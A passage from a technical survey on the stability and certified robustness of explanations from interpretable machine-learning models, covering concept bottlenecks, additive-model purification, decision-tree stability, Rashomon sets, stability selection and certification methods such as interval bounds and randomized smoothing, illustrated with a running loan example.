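Rasheed and colleagues' explanation requires that irrelevant parts of the input not affect concept scores. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* A concept's *local region* is the smallest part of the image that is enough to determine whether the concept is present, such as the tail for "tail colour". A model respects locality if changes outside that region don't change the concept's score.

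Their first measure, *locality leakage*, is the largest change in a concept's score that a search can find by altering only pixels outside the concept's region. They tested it on simple images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent, so a model couldn't use the shape at one position to predict another. Every model predicted the concepts perfectly, yet leakage ranged from 0.4 to 1.0, where 1.0 means that irrelevant pixels could move a score from one end of its scale to the other. Deeper networks leaked more, even with the number of parameters held constant. With adversarial training, leakage was still between 0.6 and 0.9.

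This search could change the irrelevant pixels by any amount, so leakage does not measure robustness to small changes. Raman and colleagues used a milder test on real photographs, blacking out parts of the image. On birds, hiding the relevant body part changed a concept's score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the tail was hidden. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the difference was larger, with average changes of 0.144 for relevant parts and 0.095 for unrelated ones.

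The labelling of the bird dataset helps to explain the result. In the version Sinha and colleagues describe, all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so a network that recognises a bird's species from its head can label the tail correctly without using the tail's pixels. The explanation is then partly circular, since the model infers the concept from the species and the species from the concept.

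Raman and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. Suppose that *s* clues from other concepts each predict a target concept with an error of at most α, and that each clue is available, independently of the others, in at least a fraction β of images. Then a predictor that uses only those clues can achieve an error of at most α + (1 − β)ˢ. With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, this limit is about 8%. High concept accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the right part of the image. More varied training data helped by breaking up some of these correlations.

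Newer designs can look more robust than they are when their concept scores barely respond even to relevant changes. In a *probabilistic concept bottleneck model*, which represents each concept as a range of possible values, hiding the relevant part of a bird moved the scores by only 0.008, about as much as hiding an unrelated part (0.007). A tail-colour score like this could pass a strict stability test even in photographs where the tail isn't visible.

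## Do explanations survive retraining?

Stability tests keep the trained model fixed and change the input. But developers also retrain their models, on new data or just with another random seed, and the same input can then receive a different explanation. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) gives the example of a medical model that is first trained on a small dataset and then retrained as more patients' records arrive. Doctors may not want to use the new model if it differs greatly from the old one.

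Two versions of a model can give different explanations even if they compute the same function, because there is often more than one way to divide a function among its features. Their explanations can also differ because they compute different functions that fit the data about equally well. A convention for how to divide the function removes only the first kind of difference.

### One function, several explanations

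A self-explaining network with two raw features as its concepts can represent *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ using the relevance scores (*x*₂, 0) or (0, *x*₁). At the input (2, 3), the first version gives contributions of (6, 0) and the second gives (0, 6). Both versions give the same output for every input, so no test of accuracy can distinguish them. If the features are independent and have the same distribution, the stability penalty that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add during training is lower on average for an equal mixture of the two versions than for either one alone. The mixture's contributions at (2, 3) are (3, 3).

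Additive models have a similar freedom once they include terms for pairs of features. Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* that a feature's contribution can move between its own curve and its interaction terms without changing any prediction. Suppose a lender's model adds one point only when an applicant has both high debt and many credit inquiries. The model could store this as an interaction worth +1, or as +1 for high debt, +1 for many inquiries, and −1 if at least one of the two is present. The totals are identical, but only the second version shows debt and inquiries as separate reasons.

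*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) removes this freedom by requiring that an interaction term contain only what single-feature terms cannot express. In a table of interaction values, every row and column must therefore average zero. The paper's *purification* algorithm subtracts each row's average from the row and adds it to the effect of the matching feature value. It does the same for the columns, repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero, and then moves the averages of the single-feature effects into the constant. The predictions stay the same because every amount subtracted from one term is added to another.

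Suppose all four combinations of debt and inquiries in the lending example are equally common. The high-debt row contains 0 and 1, so its average of 0.5 moves to debt. In the final result, the constant is 0.25, debt and inquiries each add 0.25 when high and subtract 0.25 when low, and the interaction adds 0.25 when both are high or both are low and subtracts 0.25 otherwise. Both of the lender's versions lead to this result, and an applicant with high debt and many inquiries still gets 4 × 0.25 = 1 point. The algorithm needs only one pass when all combinations are equally common. In general, the number of passes grows with the logarithm of the required precision.

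Purification gives a unique answer only for a stated distribution of the data, because the averages depend on how common each combination is. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent and have averages *m*₁ and *m*₂, the purified form of their product is

*x*₁*x*₂ = *m*₁*m*₂ + *m*₂(*x*₁ − *m*₁) + *m*₁(*x*₂ − *m*₂) + (*x*₁ − *m*₁)(*x*₂ − *m*₂)

The table shows how each version explains the output of 6 at (2, 3).

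| Version | Constant | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance scores (*x*₂, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 | – |
| Relevance scores (0, *x*₁) | 0 | 0 | 6 | – |
| Purified, averages 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Purified, averages 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When the average of *x*₂ rises from 1 to 2, the single-feature contribution of *x*₁ becomes larger than that of *x*₂, even though the model and the input have not changed.

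Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models to imitate the COMPAS risk scores. Before purification, many single-feature effects in one boosted-tree model had the opposite sign to those in other models, but the effects agreed much better once purified. Their strength still depended considerably on the assumed data distribution. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, an error that purification removed.

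The problem is smaller when training fits the single-feature curves before the interactions, as in explainable boosting machines. In one such model of deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the curve for age but significantly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a feature with many interactions. Van Ness and colleagues call purification a crucial step in fitting these machines.

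### Correlated features

Even an additive model without interactions can divide credit among correlated features in several ways. *Concurvity* means that a combination of some features' curves can reproduce another feature's curve on the available data. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) points out that concurvity arises easily in neural additive models because ordinary training does not limit how the curves relate to one another.

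In the loan example, one training run gave debt and inquiries contributions of +0.9 and +0.3, and the other gave +0.2 and +1.0. The two models could agree on the total for everyone whose debts and inquiries rise together. They disagree about a second applicant who has the same debt, credit history and income as the first, but whose inquiries contribute nothing in either model. This applicant's total is +0.6 in the first model, which means a refusal, and −0.1 in the second, which means an approval. Purification cannot reconcile the models because they are different functions. The training data may contain too few applicants of this kind to show which model is right.

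*Curve Your Enthusiasm* proposes a training penalty on correlation between the curves' outputs. If every pair of curves is uncorrelated, there is no concurvity. A stronger penalty usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and the time needed to compute the penalty grows with the square of the number of curves. The penalty may also hide a real effect. If debt and inquiries both affect repayment, the model may have to flatten one of their curves to make the two uncorrelated.

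Another option is to remove correlated features before training, because features such as height, weight and body mass index can split the importance of a single underlying factor between them. Van Ness and colleagues did this for a heart-failure model with 1,590 features and records from 363,398 patients. This shortens the explanation, but a different sample of patients might lead the developer to keep a different feature.

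The training algorithm can also change the explanation. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared algorithms for fitting generalized additive models and found that equally accurate models can learn different or even contradictory curves. Models that used only a few features sometimes missed patterns in the data and treated rare groups unfairly. Chang and colleagues considered tree-based additive models the most trustworthy overall.

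Averaging several models can reduce the influence of the random seed. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) proves that predictions are stable across seeds if their variance across seeds is small enough. This result covers only predictions, and explanations can still differ when that variance is zero, as with the two versions of *x*₁*x*₂, which make identical predictions but have opposite explanations.

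### How much does a decision tree change?

To measure how far retraining changes a decision tree, Bertsimas and Digalakis compare paths, although some tests on a path may be unnecessary. Each path limits feature *j* to a range from *l*ⱼ to *u*ⱼ and ends in a class. For numerical features, the distance between two paths is

*d*(*p*, *p*′) = Σⱼ (|*u*ⱼ − *u*′ⱼ| + |*l*ⱼ − *l*′ⱼ|) / (2*r*ⱼ) + λ · 1[the classes differ]

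where *r*ⱼ is the feature's full range and λ sets the importance of the class. The distance between two trees comes from pairing their paths so that the total is as small as possible. If one tree has more paths, each unpaired path adds an amount that depends on how much of the feature ranges it covers. Bertsimas and Digalakis divide the total by 2ᴰ(2*D* + λ), an upper limit for trees of depth *D*, to get a percentage. The order of the tests does not matter, so two trees that reach the same paths in a different order have a distance of zero.

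A tree might have one test, which refuses applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of their income. If retraining moves the threshold to 45%, each of the two paths changes by 0.05/2 = 0.025. With debt ranging from 0 to 100% and λ = 2, the distance between the old and new trees is 0.05 out of a possible 8, or 0.6%. If the new tree instead refuses everyone whose credit history is in the lower half of its range, the distance is 1.0, or 12.5%. A distance that looks small can therefore mean that the old and new explanations have no features in common.

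Bertsimas and Digalakis tested retraining on records of 930 patients with sarcoma, a type of tumour. They used the standard method to train one decision tree on half of the training data and then another on all of it. The depth fell from 4 to 2 and the number of features from 5 to 2, and the distance between the two trees was 11.21%. With their own method, both trees used the same features and only one threshold moved, by about 7% of its range. The distance between these trees was 0.18%.

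One method trains many trees on random resamples of an early batch of data and many more on resamples of the full data. For each of the later trees, it calculates the average distance to the early trees and the accuracy on held-out data. It discards any tree that another one beats on one criterion and at least equals on the other, and the developer picks from the few that remain.

Across six medical datasets, the most stable of these trees was on average 38% closer to the early trees than the most accurate one. Some of this gain is automatic, because the method selects the tree with the smallest distance and then reports that distance. The most stable tree's AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, was 4.6% lower (0.763 instead of 0.80). Its most important features were hardly more consistent. If the top three features were the same in all ten random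 splits of a dataset, only 3 different features would appear there, but the average was 7.3 for the most stable tree and 7.7 for the most accurate one.

### Looking at all the good models

Retraining shows only a few of the models that a developer might have obtained. The Rashomon set contains all of them, within a stated class and margin. For a class of models *F* and a margin ε, it is

*R* = { *f* in *F* : loss(*f*) ≤ lowest loss in *F* + ε }

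Some researchers set the margin as a percentage of the lowest loss instead. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, were the first to list this set completely for small decision trees. With ten yes-or-no features and a depth of at most 4, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, too many to check one by one. Their algorithm builds trees step by step. It calculates each partial tree's loss as if the unfinished branches will make as few errors as the data allow, and discards the tree if that loss is still too high. The set can still be enormous. On the COMPAS data, one setting with a 15% margin gave 10¹² trees.

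A complete list of the good trees allows exact statements about retraining. If every tree in the set relies on debt, so does any tree that an algorithm could return from the same data within the margin. Xin and colleagues use *model class reliance*, the range from a feature's lowest importance in the set to its highest. A high minimum means every good tree relies heavily on the feature, and a low maximum means none does. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists other ways to report importance across the set, such as a cloud of points, a distribution, or the features that are consistently more important than others.

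New data can change the Rashomon set. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a dataset of 124 observations 500 times, and the number of trees in the set varied from ten to over ten thousand. The importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, so some good trees did not rely on it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where every good tree relied on it.

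Donnelly and colleagues therefore average over resamples. For each resampled dataset, they find the Rashomon set and calculate the share of its models in which the feature's importance is at most *k*. The *Rashomon Importance Distribution* is the average of these shares at each value of *k*. Each resample has equal weight, however many models its Rashomon set contains.

They also prove how many resamples are enough. For any chosen *k*, the estimate is within *t* of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of resamples is at least

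*B* = ln(2/δ) / (2*t*²)

For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives 738 resamples. The "true value" here is what infinitely many resamples of the same dataset would give, so more resampling does not help if the dataset is unrepresentative. A separate theorem connects the estimate to the process that generated the data, but it assumes that models with nearly the same losses as the true process also give features nearly the same importance. Correlated features can make this assumption hard to justify, since swapping one for another may barely change the loss.

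The method recovered the right features in four simulations. On data from HIV-infected cells, it ranked a little-studied gene, LINC00486, highest, with a 78.4% probability of positive importance. The gene's range of importance included zero in 96.2% of resamples, so model class reliance alone would rarely have singled it out. Donnelly and colleagues call this strong evidence that good models need the gene, which seems overstated because the other 21.6% of the distribution comes from good models in which the gene's importance was zero or negative.

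Ranking features may not require a huge number of trees. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm that lists trees from best to worst, up to 100 times faster than the method of Xin and colleagues. They measured a feature's importance by how much the best achievable losses rose when they removed it. On 29 datasets, they compared the rankings from the single best tree and the 100 best trees with the ranking from the 10,000 best trees.

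| Agreement with the 10,000 best trees | Best tree only | 100 best trees |
|---|---|---|
| Top five features: Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 | 19 datasets | 26 datasets |
| Full ranking: Kendall's τ of at least 0.7 | 5 datasets | 17 datasets |

Two lists of five that share four features have a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, so a threshold of 0.8 is strict. Kendall's τ compares the order of every pair of features, and 0.7 means that 85% of pairs are in the same order. The single best tree was a fairly good guide to which features matter most but a poor guide to their full order. These rankings cover a whole dataset, so they do not show whether an individual applicant would get the same reasons. The algorithm also accepts only yes-or-no features.

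### Limiting false selections

Someone who uses an interpretable model to learn about the world may care more about whether the selected features are correct than about whether retraining selects the same ones. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) uses retraining to limit the number of wrongly selected features. It runs a feature selection method about 100 times, on a new random half of the data each time, and keeps only the features selected in at least a fraction π of the runs.

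The lasso is a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried it on 115 samples of bacteria with measurements for 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so that any link between the shuffled genes and the outcome was accidental. When they tuned the lasso for accurate predictions, as is usual, it selected 14 shuffled genes. When they instead ranked genes by how often the lasso selected them over repeated runs, the top four were all unshuffled. When they also randomly varied the lasso's penalties, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled gene.

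Their theorem limits *V*, the number of irrelevant features on the final list. If there are *p* features, a run selects *q* of them on average, and π is greater than one half, then

E(*V*) ≤ *q*² / ((2π − 1)*p*)

With *q* = 10, *p* = 200 and π = 0.9, the limit is 100/(0.8 × 200) = 0.625, so the list contains fewer than one irrelevant feature on average. The probability that it contains at least one could still be as high as 62.5%. For this upper limit to fall below 5%, each run would have to select fewer than three features on average.

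The theorem requires three assumptions:

- The observations are independent and come from the same distribution.
- The irrelevant features are *exchangeable*, meaning that the selection method has no tendency to favour some of them over others.
- The selection method is no worse than random guessing.

Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Suppose the number of inquiries has no effect on repayment but is strongly correlated with debt, which does. The lasso may then select inquiries repeatedly, while rarely selecting an irrelevant feature that is unrelated to debt. A feature can therefore pass the stability test because it is correlated with the real cause.

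Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that nothing guarantees exchangeability in real data, but the limit held very well in their numerical examples. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions "unachievable in practice", though the limit was also quite reliable in its experiments with the lasso.

*Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids the difficulty by bounding a different quantity, the expected number of features on the list that the original method would rarely select. To do this, it splits the data into pairs of complementary halves. The new bound doesn't need the original assumptions, but as *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains, it no longer applies to the number of false features. Unlike Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theorem, the revised one describes the behaviour of the selection method and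 not the process that generated the data. In the inquiries example, the original method often selects inquiries, so the new bound does not count their presence on the list as an error.

### Confidence intervals for boosting machines

A list of features does not show how much each feature's contribution might vary. For explainable boosting machines, developers have usually estimated this variation by retraining on many resamples, which is slow and has little theory behind it. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead derives confidence intervals for each feature's curve, which plots its contribution to the prediction.

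To do this, they change how the model learns. Ordinary boosting adds each new tree to the sum of the earlier ones, but their version averages the trees. As training continues, each curve settles towards a weighted sum of the training outcomes:

*f̂*(*x*) = Σᵢ *r*ᵢ(*x*) *y*ᵢ

If the outcomes contain independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the curve has standard deviation σ‖*r*(*x*)‖. For large datasets, an approximate 95% confidence interval is therefore *f̂*(*x*) ± 1.96σ‖*r*(*x*)‖. Some versions of the algorithm shrink the curves, which then need rescaling.

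The table compares one version of the new method with resampling of ordinary boosting machines on simulated data. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals for the model's whole prediction that contained the correct value.

| Features | Method | Average error (RMSE) | Coverage | Interval width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Resampling | 0.514 | 29.0% | 0.386 | 26.4 s |
| 5 | New method | 0.661 | 95.1% | 2.609 | 3.0 s |
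| 20 | Resampling | 0.583 | 51.1% | 0.801 | 43.1 s |
| 20 | New method | 1.004 | 94.8% | 3.901 | 11.6 s |

Resampling made the curves look far more certain than they were. The new intervals had almost exactly the intended coverage, but they were five to seven times as wide, and the new model's predictions were less accurate. On three of four real datasets, the two kinds of model had similar errors. On the fourth, the new method had a reported error of 0.142 and trained in 29 seconds, while the ordinary machine had a reported error of 0.013 and took more than an hour to train.

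The theory assumes that the true relationship is additive, that its curves have no jumps, and that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The simulations included one curve with a jump, and coverage was still close to 95%. The theory also limits how similar the features can be. The fastest version of the algorithm requires either very small learning steps or features whose effects hardly overlap, while the version in the table only requires that no two features have nearly the same smoothing effect. Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults, to future work.

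They also give an interval for the curve a new model would learn from an independent dataset of the same kind. Both the old curve and the new one contain random error, so the difference between them has twice the variance of either one, and the interval is √2 times as wide. Suppose a lender's model predicts the amount lost on a loan, and credit history contributes +0.7 to a prediction and inquiries +0.3, each with a 95% interval of ±0.3. For a new model the interval widens to ±0.42, so credit history could contribute anything from +0.28 to +1.12, and inquiries from −0.12 to +0.72. These ranges overlap, so the lender cannot promise that credit history will still rank above inquiries.

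Credit history contributes exactly +0.7 in the deployed model, however wide the confidence interval. A refusal letter has to report the factors that this model scored, even if a model trained on better data would have ranked them differently. The interval is useful for judging how strongly credit history is related to losses among borrowers in general.

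## Can the movement of an explanation be bounded for every nearby input?

A lender that keeps its trained model fixed may want to promise that a small change to an application cannot change the refusal letter much. The searches used to compute the local Lipschitz estimate cannot justify this promise, because they give only a lower limit on how far the explanation can move. Researchers have obtained upper limits by following the whole perturbation set through the network, averaging over noisy copies of the input, and inferring a limit from a sample of earlier inputs. Most of this work concerns post-hoc explanations, but much of the mathematics also applies to built-in ones.

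### Following a range through the network

*Interval bounds* replace each number in a calculation with its lowest and highest possible values. Suppose a unit in a network computes 2*a* − 3*b* + 1, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. At the midpoints, the result is 1.4. Changes in *a* can move it by up to 2 × 0.1 and changes in *b* by up to 3 × 0.1, so it must lie between 0.9 and 1.9. A whole layer with weights *W* and constants *d* works the same way. If its inputs have midpoints *c* and half-widths *r*, its outputs have

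midpoints *Wc* + *d* and half-widths |*W*|*r*

where |*W*| contains the weights without their signs. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to both ends of the range. Repeating these steps up to the last layer gives a range that contains every value the output can take.

The range is often wider than necessary because the calculation lets each intermediate value reach its extreme independently of the others, and the excess tends to grow with each layer. Self-explaining networks are easier to bound because their relevance scores and concepts are ordinary outputs, so the calculation can bound both in one pass through the network.

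### Certifying the order of the reasons

For a ranked list of reasons, the ranges need only be narrow enough to show which contribution is larger. Suppose a self-explaining network has two concepts, and interval bounds give these ranges for every input in the perturbation set:

| | Relevance score θ | Concept *h* | Contribution θ*h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
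| Concept 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.12 to 0.36 |

All the numbers are positive, so the lowest contribution is the product of the two lowest values and the highest is the product of the two highest. If some were negative, the limits would be the smallest and largest of the four possible products. Concept 1 contributes at least 0.40 and concept 2 at most 0.36, which certifies that concept 1 always ranks first.

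If *h*₁ could fall to 0.4, concept 1's lowest contribution would be 0.32, the ranges would overlap, and the test would fail. A failed test would not prove that the order can change, because the two concepts might always rise and fall together, with *h*₂ = *h*₁ + 0.2. Concept 1's lead would then be at least 0.8*h*₁ − 0.4(*h*₁ + 0.2) = 0.4*h*₁ − 0.08, which is never less than 0.08, so the order would be stable. Separate ranges for each contribution cannot show this, but a bound on the difference between the contributions could.

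The same test works for a list of *k* reasons. The list cannot change if the lowest possible score of every reason on it is above the highest possible score of every reason left out. Huai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Automating Model Explanations with Certified Robustness Guarantees*, built this test into an interpretable model. Their network encodes an image as a vector and measures its distance to a set of learned prototypes, and a separate part of the network gives each prototype an importance score. Training penalizes the network whenever the upper bound of a score outside the top *k* exceeds the lower bound of one inside it. Computing the bounds takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network.

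The user sees both importance scores and distances, but the certificate covers only the scores. For one image of a 7, the nearest prototype was also a 7, with a distance of 0.4349 and an importance of 0.999. Zheng and colleagues attacked a self-explaining network and changed its concepts while its relevance scores hardly moved. A similar attack could make a different prototype the nearest without violating the certificate. Huai and colleagues note that the same bounds could cover the distances, but they did not test this. A full guarantee would have to combine bounds on the scores and the distances.

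The paper also leaves unclear where its intervals start. It defines the importance network as a function of the encoder's output, but writes the perturbation set as if that network received the image directly. To cover changes to the image, the intervals have to start at the pixels and pass through the encoder as well.

Huai and colleagues tested the method by attacking it and measuring the overlap between the most important concepts before and after. On MNIST, the overlap at ε = 0.5 was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.79 without it. At ε = 1.0, it was 0.85 with the penalty and 0.70 without it. On a dataset of faces, the gains were only 0.04 and 0.05, smaller than the reported spread of most of the results. (The paper describes a lower overlap as better, but its conclusions make sense only if higher is better.) If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 1.0 lets an attacker replace the image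 with any other. An overlap of 0.85 would then mean that the attack was weak or that the importance scores hardly depend on the image. The conference paper does not report how many images passed the ranking test, so these results are evidence of resistance to one attack, not a certified success rate.

### Intervals for gradients and heatmaps

A gradient explanation is harder to bound because computing it requires a backward pass through the network. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) propagates intervals in both directions, which takes about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes. The backward pass adds uncertainty about the slopes of ReLUs, which are 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. If a unit's input might have either sign, the interval for its slope has to run from 0 to 1. With a weight of 2 before this unit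 and 3 after it, the interval for the gradient along that path runs from 0 to 6, even if the input can barely cross zero.

Wicker and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the gradient's ranges narrow by adding their total width to the training loss. This pushes the network towards a constant gradient around each training example. In the extreme case, the network becomes a linear model, whose explanation is stable because its weights are the same for every input. Part of the robustness comes from making the network simpler. On MNIST, each increase of 0.01 in the perturbation size used for training lowered accuracy by about 2%. For images of skin conditions and chest X-rays, the drops were 5% and 3%.

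Only networks trained this way received useful certificates on all six datasets. An ordinary network for chest X-rays resisted attacks well, but the method could not certify it. The bounds may have been too loose, or the attacks too weak.

Many of these certificates rule out particular false explanations but do not guarantee that the explanation stays the same. On MNIST, a hypothetical attacker tries to make the explanation highlight a small square in a corner of the image. Wicker and colleagues proved that, for a small fully connected network, no possible image could produce such an explanation. On an income dataset and a credit-rating dataset, the attacker tries to make gender one of the five features with the largest gradients. A lender could use this kind of certificate to show that no slight change to an application can make the model appear to rely on gender, but not to show whether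 the model does rely on it.

The same calculation can cover changes to the model. Wicker and colleagues replace each weight with a range, such as 2.5% on either side of its value, and bound the gradient for every network in that range. This limits how far someone can move the explanation by making small edits to the weights. Retraining usually changes the weights by much more, so the certificate does not establish that explanations stay consistent after retraining.

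Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, applied interval-style bounds to heatmaps. A *class activation map* explains a convolutional network whose last convolutional layer feeds an average and then a linear classifier. The map's value at position (*i*, *j*) is

*M*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

where *f*ₖ is the output of filter *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight for the predicted class. Researchers usually treat the map as a post-hoc explanation, but adding up its values gives the class score, apart from a constant factor. It therefore resembles the list of contributions in an additive model, except that the filters have no agreed meaning.

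The CORGI algorithm uses an existing verifier to bound every filter's output. It finds the lowest possible value of the map at a position by combining positive weights with the filters' lower bounds and negative weights with their upper bounds. It then applies the ranking test to the top *k* positions and searches for the largest perturbation that passes.

For a photograph of a "no entry" sign, the certified limit for the top 15 positions was 0.0009 per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file with 256 levels, so changing any pixel value by even one level exceeds the limit. Loose bounds may not be the reason the limit is so small. In tests on 200 images of two kinds of sign, the smallest successful attack was typically about five times the certified limit. If the same ratio holds for the "no entry" sign, changes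 of little more than one brightness level could alter its top 15 positions.

Requiring the same 15 positions is a strict condition when the 15th and 16th values are almost equal. Gu and colleagues found that both the certified limit and the size of a successful attack increased with the gap between these two values. They also certified a weaker property, that the original top *k* positions stay within a somewhat longer list. Adding the first few positions to the list raised the certified limit considerably, but further additions helped less.

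CORGI certifies the heatmap for the originally predicted class but does not check that the network still predicts that class. To guarantee both the heatmap and the prediction, a developer can take the smaller of CORGI's limit and a separate limit for the prediction. CORGI's limit was almost always smaller in these tests. The method took about a minute per image on a network with four convolutional layers, and Gu and colleagues say it does not yet scale to the networks in real vehicles.

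### Adding noise to obtain a guaranteed radius

Randomized smoothing avoids tracing the network's internal values. It starts with a yes-or-no question about the explanation, such as whether debt is among the top two reasons. A program adds fresh normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the input, answers the question for each copy, and takes the majority answer as the smoothed answer.

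Suppose the answer is "yes" with probability *p*, and an attacker then moves the input by a distance *r*. In the worst case, all the noisy inputs that give "no" lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path. Noise along any one direction is also normal with standard deviation σ, so this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(*p*) away from the original input. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction *p* of a normal distribution lies. After the move, the probability of "yes" is still at least

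Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ)

where Φ is the ordinary cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, and the majority answer stays "yes", as long as

*r* < σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. The argument holds for any network, including very large ones.

In practice, *p* has to be estimated, so the certificate is statistical. If all 100 noisy copies give "yes", a developer can be 99.9% confident only that *p* is at least 0.933. With σ = 0.25, the largest radius that 100 copies can support at this confidence is therefore about 0.375. More noise can increase the radius, but it may also make the explanation less informative or the answers less consistent.

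In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify each pixel of a heatmap separately. They first label the top *K*% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. A pixel is certified if it receives the same label with a probability above 0.75 when Gaussian noise is added to the image. Otherwise, the method abstains. With a noise level of σ = 0.15, the guaranteed radius is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. Earlier certificates gave a single number for a whole image, such as a minimum overlap between two heatmaps, so one unstable region could weaken the guarantee for the entire image.

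The radius is a Euclidean distance over all the pixel values in the image. If these run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 allows an attacker to change about 650 of the 150,528 values in a colour image by one brightness level each, or a single value by about 26 levels. It does not cover changing every value by one level.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 post-hoc methods on five image classifiers, including one transformer on which two of the methods did not run. They used 100 images that two of the classifiers had identified with high confidence. Most methods that trace gradients back to the pixels received almost no certificates. The best overall were RISE, which covers random parts of the image and observes the effect, and LRP, which passes the prediction score backwards through the layers. Explanations of the network's final layer were generally more robust than explanations of the pixels, because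 they are coarser.

A high certification rate did not always mean a useful explanation. For the final layer, two gradient methods had some of the highest rates, but their heatmaps were nearly constant, grid-like patterns. Anani and colleagues placed four images in a grid and checked whether the certified pixels fell in the image containing the class being explained. The two gradient methods did no better than chance. A common test of faithfulness did not reveal this problem, because removing the pixels they highlighted still sharply reduced the classifier's confidence.

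### Which explanation does smoothing certify?

The certificate covers the majority answer over noisy copies of the input, not the explanation of the original input. Smoothing a post-hoc explanation only replaces one heatmap with another, but smoothing an interpretable model's explanation separates it from the computation that produces the prediction, unless the developer smooths the prediction too.

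An additive model allows both, as with the lender's three-month average, because the averaged contributions add up exactly to the averaged total. Averaging over random noise also guarantees a limit on movement. If a quantity lies between *A* and *B*, its average over noise with standard deviation σ changes by at most (*B* − *A*)/(σ√(2π)) per unit of distance. In the loan example, credit history contributes between −0.9 and +1.2. With σ = 3 months, its averaged contribution can change by at most 2.1/7.52, or about 0.28, per month, which is less than half the original curve's drop of 0.6.

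In self-explaining networks, a concept's contribution is the product of its relevance score θ and its value *h*, and averaging the two separately does not preserve that product. If θ and *h* are both 1 in half of the noisy copies and both 0 in the other half, the average contribution is 0.5, but the product of the averages is 0.25. A developer would have to average the contributions directly and show those averages to the user.

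Majority votes can also produce an explanation that the model did not produce for any noisy copy. Suppose the model produces exactly two reasons for every noisy copy of an application: debt and credit history for 40% of copies, debt and inquiries for 30%, and credit history and inquiries for the remaining 30%. Debt and credit history each appear for 70% of copies and inquiries for 60%, so a separate majority vote on each reason includes all three. Each vote may have its own valid certificate, even though the model never produces all three reasons together.

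The method needs only the output of an explanation map, so it could certify relevance scores, concept scores or prototype matches, as well as the predicted classes that Zhang and colleagues certified. A variant that hides features at random, rather than adding noise, is instead used to show that an explanation is enough to support the prediction.

### Voting over parts of a graph

*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) also uses votes, but without random noise or a statistical margin of error. Its method, XGNNCert, applies to graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules, where the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. The explanation is a list of the *k* most important edges. An attacker may add or delete a limited number of edges, but may not delete those in the explanation.

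XGNNCert divides the input graph into *T* subgraphs by assigning every possible edge to one of *T* groups, using a fixed formula based on the index numbers of the edge's two nodes. These subgraphs contain too few edges for an explanation, so XGNNCert adds some groups of edges from the *complete graph*, which connects every pair of nodes. The attacker cannot change the added edges, so changing one edge of the input alters at most one subgraph.

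The network classifies each subgraph, and the most common class becomes the prediction. An explanation method then scores the edges in the subgraphs assigned that class, and each of these subgraphs votes for its highest-scoring edges. The explanation is the *k* edges of the input graph with the most votes. Excluding the other subgraphs keeps reasons for a different decision out of the explanation.

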